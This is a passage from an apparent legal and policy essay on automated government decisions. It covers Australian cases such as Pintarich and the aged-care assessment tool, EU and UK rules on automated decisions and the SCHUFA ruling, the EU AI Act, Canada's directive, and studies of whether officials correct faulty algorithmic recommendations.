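The joint statement reports more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. The figure of 964 covers more than two years but only one legal power, so most of the 80,000 presumably came under other rules, such as the four-week limit for reconnecting. A fault in one of those rules could affect far more people than the fault the Ombudsman investigated.

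How much people now contribute to these decisions is disputed. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) claims that the restored penalties allow cancellation "without human oversight", which is hard to reconcile with the A$44 million. The claim could still be partly right if officials handle some kinds of cancellation and software handles others. Where the law uses "may", the test is whether an official considers the person's circumstances and can then choose to leave the payment unchanged.

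### A letter that was not a decision

Unlike the job seekers, Joseph Pintarich received good news in a computer-generated letter, but the tax office later said that nobody had made the decision described in it. The Federal Court's ruling in his case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), is Australia's best-known judgment on whether software can make a decision without a person.

In November 2014 Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. A tax officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with Pintarich by phone. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Celantano wrote in his note that he had asked for the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Pintarich asked for the terms in writing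 to take to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter, in a deputy commissioner's name, offered to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him it was still considering his request about the interest. In May 2015 it demanded another A$344,604.90, and a year later it agreed to cancel only part of the interest.

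Pintarich argued that the letter had already settled the matter, so the office had no power to decide it again. The trial judge ruled against him, and in May 2018 he lost his appeal by two judges to one.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest has two elements: someone must reach a conclusion through a mental process, and an outward act must express that conclusion. The letter was the outward act, but Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. Nobody else had considered it either, so there was no decision.

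They accepted that this might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable. But they thought such cases would be rare, and that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the majority's description of a decision was becoming out of date. Departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, with no person involved unless someone sought a review. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the necessary authority and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without reading it, missing an error. The letter is still the official's decision, though a mistaken one.

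Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare as people and software shared more of the work. He was also concerned about the bank, which had lent the money after seeing the letter.

The majority gives the better account of Celantano's thinking, but Kerr's test is fairer to the person who receives the letter. Pintarich could not have known whether anyone had considered his request, and the tax office held all the evidence on that question. The High Court refused in October 2018 to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018), so the majority's ruling stands.

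### If software closes the case

Software might cancel a woman's benefit and send her a letter in an official's name. On the majority's reasoning, she could argue that no official reached a conclusion, so nobody decided to cancel the benefit and the government still owes it to her.

The same argument could make it harder for her to challenge the agency in court. Pintarich sued under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, which mainly allows people to challenge decisions. An agency might argue that without a decision there is nothing to review. This argument should not always succeed. The majority accepted that their definition might not apply to all issues, and distinguished earlier cases about what counts as a decision under review legislation. The woman could also challenge the agency's conduct or its failure to decide, or ask a court to order officials to do their legal duty.

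Parliament can avoid the problem by legislating that a computer's output counts as a decision. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, DEWR's secretary may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law then treats as the secretary's own. A job seeker whose payment the software cancels therefore has a decision to challenge. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that this does not make the cancellation lawful. Although the section makes the secretary the decision-maker, no one has considered whether to cancel the payment. In its guidance, his office adds that the courts have not yet settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

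*Pintarich* is therefore most dangerous where no such section applies and the letter is favourable. Someone who receives a letter waiving her debt may commit the money elsewhere, as Pintarich did, and then learn that the waiver never existed. Pintarich might have done better by arguing that the letter was a binding contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. He raised both points only on appeal, and the judges ruled that it was too late.

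The ruling also offers little protection against an official who glances at "close" and clicks to agree, because she has arguably reached a conclusion. A court could accept that she made a decision and still find it unlawful because she ignored the person's circumstances. Under European law, the test is instead how heavily the outcome depended on the software's result.

### Aged-care assessors and the missing override

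A newer dispute concerns the Integrated Assessment Tool, which since November 2025 has helped determine how much government-funded care older Australians receive at home. An assessor interviews the person and records their health, mobility and circumstances. Fixed rules then place them in one of eight funding classes.

Guidance issued in May 2025 allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate inquiry heard officials had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove that power. If both accounts are right, the guidance described a power that officials had already decided to remove. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* says that assessors can still depart from the result in a small set of predefined circumstances, and that the Ombudsman was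 investigating complaints. These are press accounts, and the exact limits on an assessor's power depend on the Aged Care Rules 2025.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" because assessors must first record their advice in the tool, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). This fairly describes how the tool gets its information, but it does not address the complaint that an experienced clinician can't correct a result she believes is wrong.

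The health department has since added a function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Critics quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* call it a workaround. The function should help if the assessor ticked the wrong box, but if every answer is accurate and the rules still assign too little care, the assessor can change the result only by recording something untrue.

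### The promised national law

The Royal Commission recommended that the government reform the law on automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on common rules for federal agencies. These plans were still not law when the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025, more than two years after the Commission.

The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework for employment services, covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted one and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023, but the secretary then postponed it so that it would be consistent with the government-wide reforms. After more than three years, job seekers still did not have the required protections. The Ombudsman thought the secretary should have made the rules and revised them later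 if necessary.

A narrower reform is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. Under amendments to the Privacy Act, federal agencies and many companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. A job seeker could then learn from a privacy policy that software plays a part in cancelling benefits, but not whether an official had considered her case before the payments stopped.

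## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

In Pintarich's case, Australian judges held that a letter was not a decision because no official had reached a conclusion about his debt. The EU's highest court looked instead at the effect on the person, holding in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be a decision, even if somebody else has the final say on the loan.

The court was interpreting Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Britain kept the article after leaving the EU, then replaced it in February 2026. Neither version covers police investigations, which have separate rules, so the woman whose back door was forced cannot simply rely on the arguments that worked against banks.

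### The conditions in Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Automated processing can be very simple. Robodebt's averaging and MiDAS's logic trees would both have counted if they had run in the EU. The article expressly includes profiling, but it also covers decisions made without it. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, finances or reliability.

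A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, as cancelling a benefit does. As examples of similarly significant effects, the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involvement.

A decision that meets all these conditions is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or a law authorises it and protects her interests. Public bodies usually have to rely on such a law, because a benefit claimant signs no contract and can hardly refuse consent when she needs the money. The person must also be able to give her point of view, contest the result and have a human intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, face further restrictions.

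European data-protection authorities advised in 2018 that an agency could not get around the word "solely" merely by having an official click "agree" at the end, and Sales's account of meaningful oversight is similar. That guidance still treated the official's click as the moment of decision, but the SCHUFA case moved attention to an earlier point.

### SCHUFA: a score that settles the loan

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to someone known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked what data the company held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

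The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It read "decision" broadly, to cover any act that can significantly affect a person, including calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated profiling. The German court had found that a poor score "leads, in almost all cases, to the refusal" of the loan (judgment quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). The score was a decision under Article 22 because the bank "draws strongly" on it.

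The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court called this "a lacuna in legal protection", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

This part of the reasoning fits a single public agency less well. Kent Police both operated its scoring tool and closed the cases, so a victim would not be caught between two organisations. But the court's reading of "decision" does not depend on two organisations being involved. If an official follows a score in almost every case, the person is in the same position whether or not the score came from outside the agency.

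The court set no percentage for "strongly", and a count of how often officials agree with the software would not alone show how strongly they rely on it. Spanish officers leave about 95% of VioGén's scores unchanged, but some of them may have reached the same view independently. A better test is what they would have done without the score. Outsiders rarely have evidence about that, so it matters who has to prove it.

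Courts have since taken different approaches to proof. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court presumed that a business that pays for a score is decisively influenced by it, unless someone shows otherwise. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), was stricter. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and the data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain its scoring. A lower court dismissed the agency's complaint against that order. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the dismissal because the lower court had not identified an actual decision about the man, and a mere possibility that the score had harmed him was not enough.

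The burgled woman could easily point to a decision, since the police force wrote to tell her it had closed her case. She would find it harder to show that the software determined that decision. The Bayreuth presumption would help her, but a court might not extend it to a force that built its own tool.

### Austria's three groups of job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, provided the first prominent test of SCHUFA's reasoning on a public agency. From 2016 it developed a statistical model to estimate how likely each unemployed person was to find work. The model used ten kinds of information: age group, gender, country group, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupation, previous career, the regional job market and the length of the person's case with the AMS. It placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.

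The AMS wanted to give the most support to the middle group. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training courses. An adviser was supposed to discuss the result with each job seeker and make the final assessment.

The model was due to become compulsory for advisers in January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned it, arguing that no law authorised this use of people's data and that busy advisers might simply adopt the result. A federal court lifted the ban that December. It reasoned that the decisions were not solely automated because advisers made the final choice.

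The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned that ruling two weeks after SCHUFA. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) held that the model's output could count as a decision even if advisers had the final say, because the bank in SCHUFA had the final say too. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the model, but the model could still be decisive.

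The employment service's governing statute allowed the AMS to process the data to assess people's prospects, but the court found no provision in it that clearly authorised automated decisions of this kind. The court left open whether another legal basis existed. It also could not tell how much the model influenced decisions, because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how they were supposed to use the result, so it sent the case back to have this determined.

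On 1 September 2025 the federal court ruled for the AMS again, this time after examining the process in detail. PPC Land reports these findings:

- Advisers always interviewed the job seeker before making the assessment.
- They could see an explanation of the classification and ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible.
- They could correct the result, and the software could not later overwrite the correction.
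- Managers could see how often advisers made changes and step in if someone accepted every result.
- Job seekers could complain to an ombudsman at their local office.

The court concluded that the advisers' part was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". The sergeant in the burglary example would not meet most of the criteria on this list. She never speaks to the victim and sees no explanation, and her managers are more likely to question her for keeping a case open than for closing one.

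The ruling is weaker evidence of how advisers would have behaved, because the model never came into compulsory use and the court relied heavily on the AMS's rules, training and monitoring plans. The data protection authority, by contrast, had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a machine's recommendations. Records of how often advisers corrected the model's result during the pilot, and for whom, would have been better evidence.

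Such records may no longer exist. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with the model in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of about €2.5 million of development work. Its head, Johannes Kopf, complained that the service had waited five years to learn that it had acted lawfully, and said it would not revive the model. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal, though the outcome would make little difference to job seekers.

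### What an explanation has to contain

If Article 22 applies, a person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU explained what this means in a February 2025 ruling. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month plan because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough.

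An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain how it had reached its result, and the customer was still trying to enforce that order when the case went to the CJEU. The CJEU held that the agency must describe, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The CJEU suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

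Kent's formula shows how useful such an explanation could be. Take the assault case described earlier that scores 0.43, with a prompt report, a willing victim, CCTV, a cooperating witness and evidence from a police officer. Three of the eight facts are missing. If the case had any one of them, it would cross the threshold:

| Fact added | New score |
|---|---|
| A link to another case | 0.58 |
| Forensic evidence | 0.83 |
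| A named suspect | 0.96 |

The victim can use this without understanding logistic regression. If he remembers that the attacker left a jacket behind, he knows to tell the police. Telling a Robodebt recipient that the department had averaged her wages would have helped her in the same way, because she would have known at once that she had not earned them evenly.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that Austrian law generally denied people access if it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. The company must give the allegedly secret material to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see.

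This is a sensible compromise for a commercial formula, because a judge can check the explanation without handing the formula to competitors. But the customer still has to bring a dispute and wait for the outcome. Public agencies have a weaker claim to secrecy when they wrote the rules themselves, but they may not own all the software. The fraud bureau's contractor, for instance, had the only up-to-date copy of the scoring matrix.

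### Why police closures fall under other rules

When police process personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime, EU Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR. Each member country writes the directive's requirements into its own law. Article 11 requires countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her, unless a law authorises them and gives her at least the right to human intervention.

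Separate rules make sense when the person is a suspect. A burglar should not be able to use his right of access to learn that police have connected him to a van. The directive therefore gives people weaker rights to information, and its right of access does not cover the logic of an automated decision. The judgment about the phone contract does not directly help someone complaining about a police score.

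This makes less sense for victims, because they usually want the police to know more. A woman who asks why police closed her case is unlikely to destroy evidence. But her right to an explanation depends on what the police used the data for, and they used it to decide whether to pursue an investigation.

There is a good argument that SCHUFA's broad reading of "decision" should apply under the directive, since the wording of Article 11 is close to that of Article 22 and a person may be just as dependent on a score in either setting. But we can't assume that it does. CJEU rulings made after 2020 do not bind British courts, although those courts may take them into account.

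British police follow Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which put the directive into UK law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Part 3's rules on automated decisions along with the general ones, with effect from 5 February 2026.

### Can a victim be "significantly affected"?

Under the new Part 3, a decision is significant only if it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant adverse effect". Before February 2026, Part 3 also covered any decision that "significantly affects" the person, without the word "adverse". This small change gives a police force an extra argument against the burgled woman.

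The force would say that closing her case left her no worse off than she was after the burglar took her laptop. She had no enforceable right to an investigation, so the closure did not deprive her of one, and the force would probably not have solved the crime anyway.

The woman could reply that the law plainly covers victims, since Part 3 requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between data about suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses. The effect on her does not have to be legal. She has lost the chance of recovering her laptop and seeing the burglar caught before he comes back. European courts have treated the refusal of a €10 phone plan as a matter for Article 22, and many people would consider that a smaller loss than hers.

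That comparison helps her, but nobody asked the CJEU whether losing the phone plan was serious enough, and the GDPR does not require the effect to be adverse. The chance she lost may also have been small. In the random check of Kent's tool, police solved fewer than one in a hundred of the low-scoring cases. If other closures are similar, a judge might reasonably call most victims' loss insignificant.

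Part 3, however, refers to the effect on the particular person, not the average victim. Her chance was better than the score suggested because the officer's notes contained part of a van's number plate. She would have a fair argument if she could show this, but she needs the explanation to learn of it.

Other victims would have stronger claims. If a police force closed a report of serious violence on a score alone, the victim could argue from the human-rights duty to investigate that the closure had an adverse legal effect. Someone who lost £60,000 to fraud and whose report nobody read would easily show that the closure was automated, and the chance of recovering that much money is worth more than a small chance of recovering a laptop. The clearest case would be a woman in Spain who receives less police protection because of a low VioGén score. Few judges would doubt that this affected her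 significantly, so the dispute would be about how far the officer relied on the score.

Ministers could settle the question for the UK. The 2025 Act lets them make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that describe which decisions have a similarly significant adverse effect. Those regulations could include or exclude early closures of reported crimes.

### What changed in Britain in February 2026

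The 2025 Act loosened Article 22, so a public body or company may now make a significant decision by software alone for most purposes if it provides safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

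| Rules | Effect that counts | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general (GDPR, Article 22) | Legal or similarly significant | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| EU, police (Directive 2016/680, Article 11) | Adverse legal, or significant | Prohibited unless a law authorises it |
| UK, general, since February 2026 | Legal or similarly significant | Allowed with safeguards |
| UK, police, since February 2026 | Adverse legal, or similarly significant and adverse | Allowed with safeguards |

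The agency must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act sets no deadlines for these steps, but ministers can add them, along with other details. Under the old police rules, a force had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that software alone had made the decision. She then had a month to ask for reconsideration.

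Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. If a solely automated decision relies even partly on such data, a public body generally needs explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. Under the general rules, a body relying on such a law must also show a substantial public interest. The looser permission would therefore make little difference to many disability benefit decisions. The stricter rules could also apply to a crime-sorting tool that used information about a victim's disability to decide whether she was vulnerable.

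Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. That brings British law close to SCHUFA's "draws strongly", although the British test concerns the final decision and does not treat the score as a separate decision. A solvability score may not be profiling, since it mainly evaluates a case rather than a person, but heavy use of the score would still be relevant to whether human involvement was meaningful.

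The Act has a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision", so a chance to intervene would take a decision outside that category even if nobody used it. Parliament did not use this wording for the police, so a force that closes files by default unless a sergeant objects could not rely only on her freedom to object. The sergeant with eight minutes and a preselected answer would be hard to describe as meaningfully involved.

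Police can withhold the safeguards when necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, but they must then have a person meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A force would struggle to argue that telling a victim about a closure would harm an investigation it had just ended. If it did use the exemption, the victim would get what she most needs, an officer who reads the file, but she might never know it had happened.

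### The regulator's draft guidance

The ICO consulted on new draft guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The draft covers the general rules, not Part 3, and refers police to separate guidance.

One example in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) is nevertheless close to crime sorting. A hospital uses software to predict how urgent each patient's condition is. If it then sorts patients by that prediction without meaningful human involvement, it is making automated decisions about them. Although the hospital has refused nobody treatment, the order in which it sees patients can matter as much as a refusal. If the same test applied to a police force, it could not easily defend its software by calling it "only triage".

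The ICO also warns organisations to consider the decision, its effect and the human's role together, because someone who misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. In Kent, for example, people were involved, since control-room staff read each report and answered the eight questions. But if the relevant decision is whether to close the case, what matters is whether anyone could and did weigh the recommendation after it appeared.

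### The case for and against the looser permission

*UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles while keeping protection against unfairness. Automated decisions can be quicker and more consistent, and the ICO adds that organisations can audit and improve the criteria. A prohibition also discourages honesty, because it gives an agency a strong reason to put a nominal reviewer at the end of an automated process and claim that she decides. If the agency may lawfully admit that software decides, it can have her handle objections instead.

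That works only if people object when something has gone wrong. Under the CJEU's reading of Article 22, an unauthorised automated decision is unlawful whether or not the person affected complains. The British rules now rely more heavily on the person asking for human intervention. Someone whose benefit stops will probably ask, but the burglary victim who thinks an officer checked the van will not, and the mistake will never appear in the force's figures.

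Agencies may also fail to recognise their own automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The group was small and made up of private employers, but an organisation that believes its staff are making the decisions will not offer the safeguards for automated ones. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

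The looser permission is easiest to defend for decisions that people notice and can reverse, such as a wrongly calculated payment, and hardest for closures that look correct from the outside. To address this difference, ministers could use their power under the Act to require agencies to tell people promptly, in the decision letter, that software made the decision and which facts it used.

### The EU's AI Act

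The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its list includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes police systems that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so VioGén may be covered.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its results, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, though special rules apply to the police.

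Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most of these systems. The body must describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, including those made by a human official. An agency could therefore owe the person an explanation even if an official read the whole file carefully, although Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply in that case. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and other laws can restrict the right.

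The Act would miss several of the systems described so far. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. MiDAS and Robodebt would therefore probably have fallen outside the definition, although they did more documented harm than most sophisticated models. Crime solvability tools are not clearly on the high-risk list. They estimate whether police can solve a case, not whether someone will commit a crime or become a victim. The list does include profiling people during an investigation, and a lawyer might argue that a particular tool does this, but it would be harder to show for a burglary with no suspect.

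Agencies also have longer to prepare, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. It postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. A woman in Spain who receives a low risk score before December 2027 cannot rely on the Act's oversight duties.

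In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate bill. It wanted to rewrite the article as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, and to make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not include these changes. The proposed changes would matter more to banks than to benefit offices, which would still need a law to authorise their decisions.

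### Canada's rules before launch

Canada's federal government has tried to avoid the argument over what counts as a decision. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one, so it still applies when someone in the department approves the recommendation.

Before launching a system, the department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The answers place the system at one of four levels, according to how seriously it could affect people and how easily the harm could be undone. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels. The department can explain common results on a website at the lowest level, while at the upper levels it must give the person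 a meaningful explanation with each refusal.

This has a practical advantage over Article 22. Before anyone is affected, someone has to consider who will review the cases, instead of a court deciding years later how much an official relied on a score. In Austria, answering that question took from 2020 to 2025. Because the assessment is published, a person can also learn about the system even if she suspects nothing about her own case.

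The weakness is that departments largely rate their own systems. An agency that considers closing a case a minor administrative step may assign it a low level, at which nobody has to review the individual file. The directive is also an internal government policy, not a statute. It does not bind local police or provincial agencies, and a person cannot claim damages just because a department ignored it.

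It also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the start of a project but, as Robodebt showed, legal advice helps only if somebody acts on it.

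## Experiments on whether officials correct wrong recommendations

The British, European and Canadian rules on human involvement protect people only if reviewers notice when a recommendation is wrong. Some researchers have tested this by giving participants wrong advice in an experiment and counting how often they follow it. Others have studied real decisions after learning that staff had worked with faulty scores. So far, staff who had their own information about each case have done best at rejecting wrong recommendations.

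### Dutch experiments on advice about teachers

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, the algorithm group did not follow the prediction more often than the expert group, so the results did not show that people defer to machines as such.

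The comparison shows only that participants did not give advice more weight because it came from a machine. They may still have trusted the algorithm too much, since they could have given too much weight to both kinds of advice.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

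An official who defers to every recommendation passes on the software's mistakes. If she defers selectively, she might correct a wrong prediction about a teacher from the majority but leave the same mistake in place for a teacher from the minority. Each correction would look like good oversight, but together they would make outcomes less equal than if she had changed nothing.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, but this time it also found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. But civil servants may also differ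 from other participants in their training, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave a statistical tool to the child-welfare call workers who decide whether a report of neglect or abuse should go to a social worker for investigation. The tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child was to be removed from home or the family to be reported again. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and call workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

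The county later discovered that a technical fault had entered zeros for some of the score's inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports, up to December 2017.

| What staff saw | Share they sent for investigation |
|---|---|
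| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | around 30% |

Staff were particularly good at noticing scores that were too low, the mistake that leads an agency to close a case it should have pursued. They investigated cases that deserved the "mandatory" label about as often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Social workers' visits supported these choices. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

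Staff did pay some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among cases that warranted the "mandatory" label.

They were less good at resisting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They still investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken "mandatory" label, although some of those investigations were probably justified, because a score could be wrong by only a point or two and the call could give staff other reasons to worry. The researchers also measured errors against the score the tool should have shown, which might itself have misjudged the danger to the child.

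### Why the call workers could resist

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that call workers knew what the caller had said and could still find the correct facts in the county's records. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Because the researchers studied past cases, they could not test how much each advantage contributed.

The participants in the Dutch experiments had no records to search, and no child depended on their answers. The experiments also tested a different question, whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert, so their results do not conflict with Allegheny's.

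Whether a worker could catch an error also depended on its type. A call worker could catch a false zero by looking at the record, but if the record was wrong, she would have seen the same false information that the tool used. The burgled woman's case resembles the Allegheny fault, because the van was in the officer's notes but missing from the field that the software read. A sergeant could catch the mistake by opening the notes, if she had time to read them in her eight minutes.

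The county's experience may not last, even where other agencies can copy it, because an agency that has used a tool for ten years may have few staff left who learned the work without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that newer staff might need special training in how to use the other records.

### Overseers who were warned about discrimination

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct advice that they knew might discriminate (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

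One group received no advice. Another received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The third received advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Both groups with advice also saw how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant.

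The warning did not change how often people followed the advice, and human oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. Italians and Germans each tended to favour people of their own nationality.

The Commission's accounts appear to conflict on how much the advice influenced overseers. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. A conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues helps to reconcile the two accounts by reporting that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. Choosing between two applicants at random would have matched the advice about half the time, so the advice seems to have had a modest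 influence, and participants did not discount it when it came from the discriminatory model.

Some participants may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. The experiment paid them more if the person they chose performed well, and paid nothing for fairness. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. An official whose manager counts cleared cases faces a similar conflict. Telling her to be more vigilant will not help if she already sees the problem but believes her employer wants the case closed.

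Other hiring experiments have found a stronger influence. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes one at the University of Washington in which participants chose three candidates to interview from a group of five, four of whom were equally qualified. Their choices shifted towards the racial bias that the researchers had built into the AI's advice. The bias in their choices fell by 13% when they first took an implicit association test, which is intended to reveal unconscious preferences. Like the Joint Research Centre's study, this one did not test public officials.

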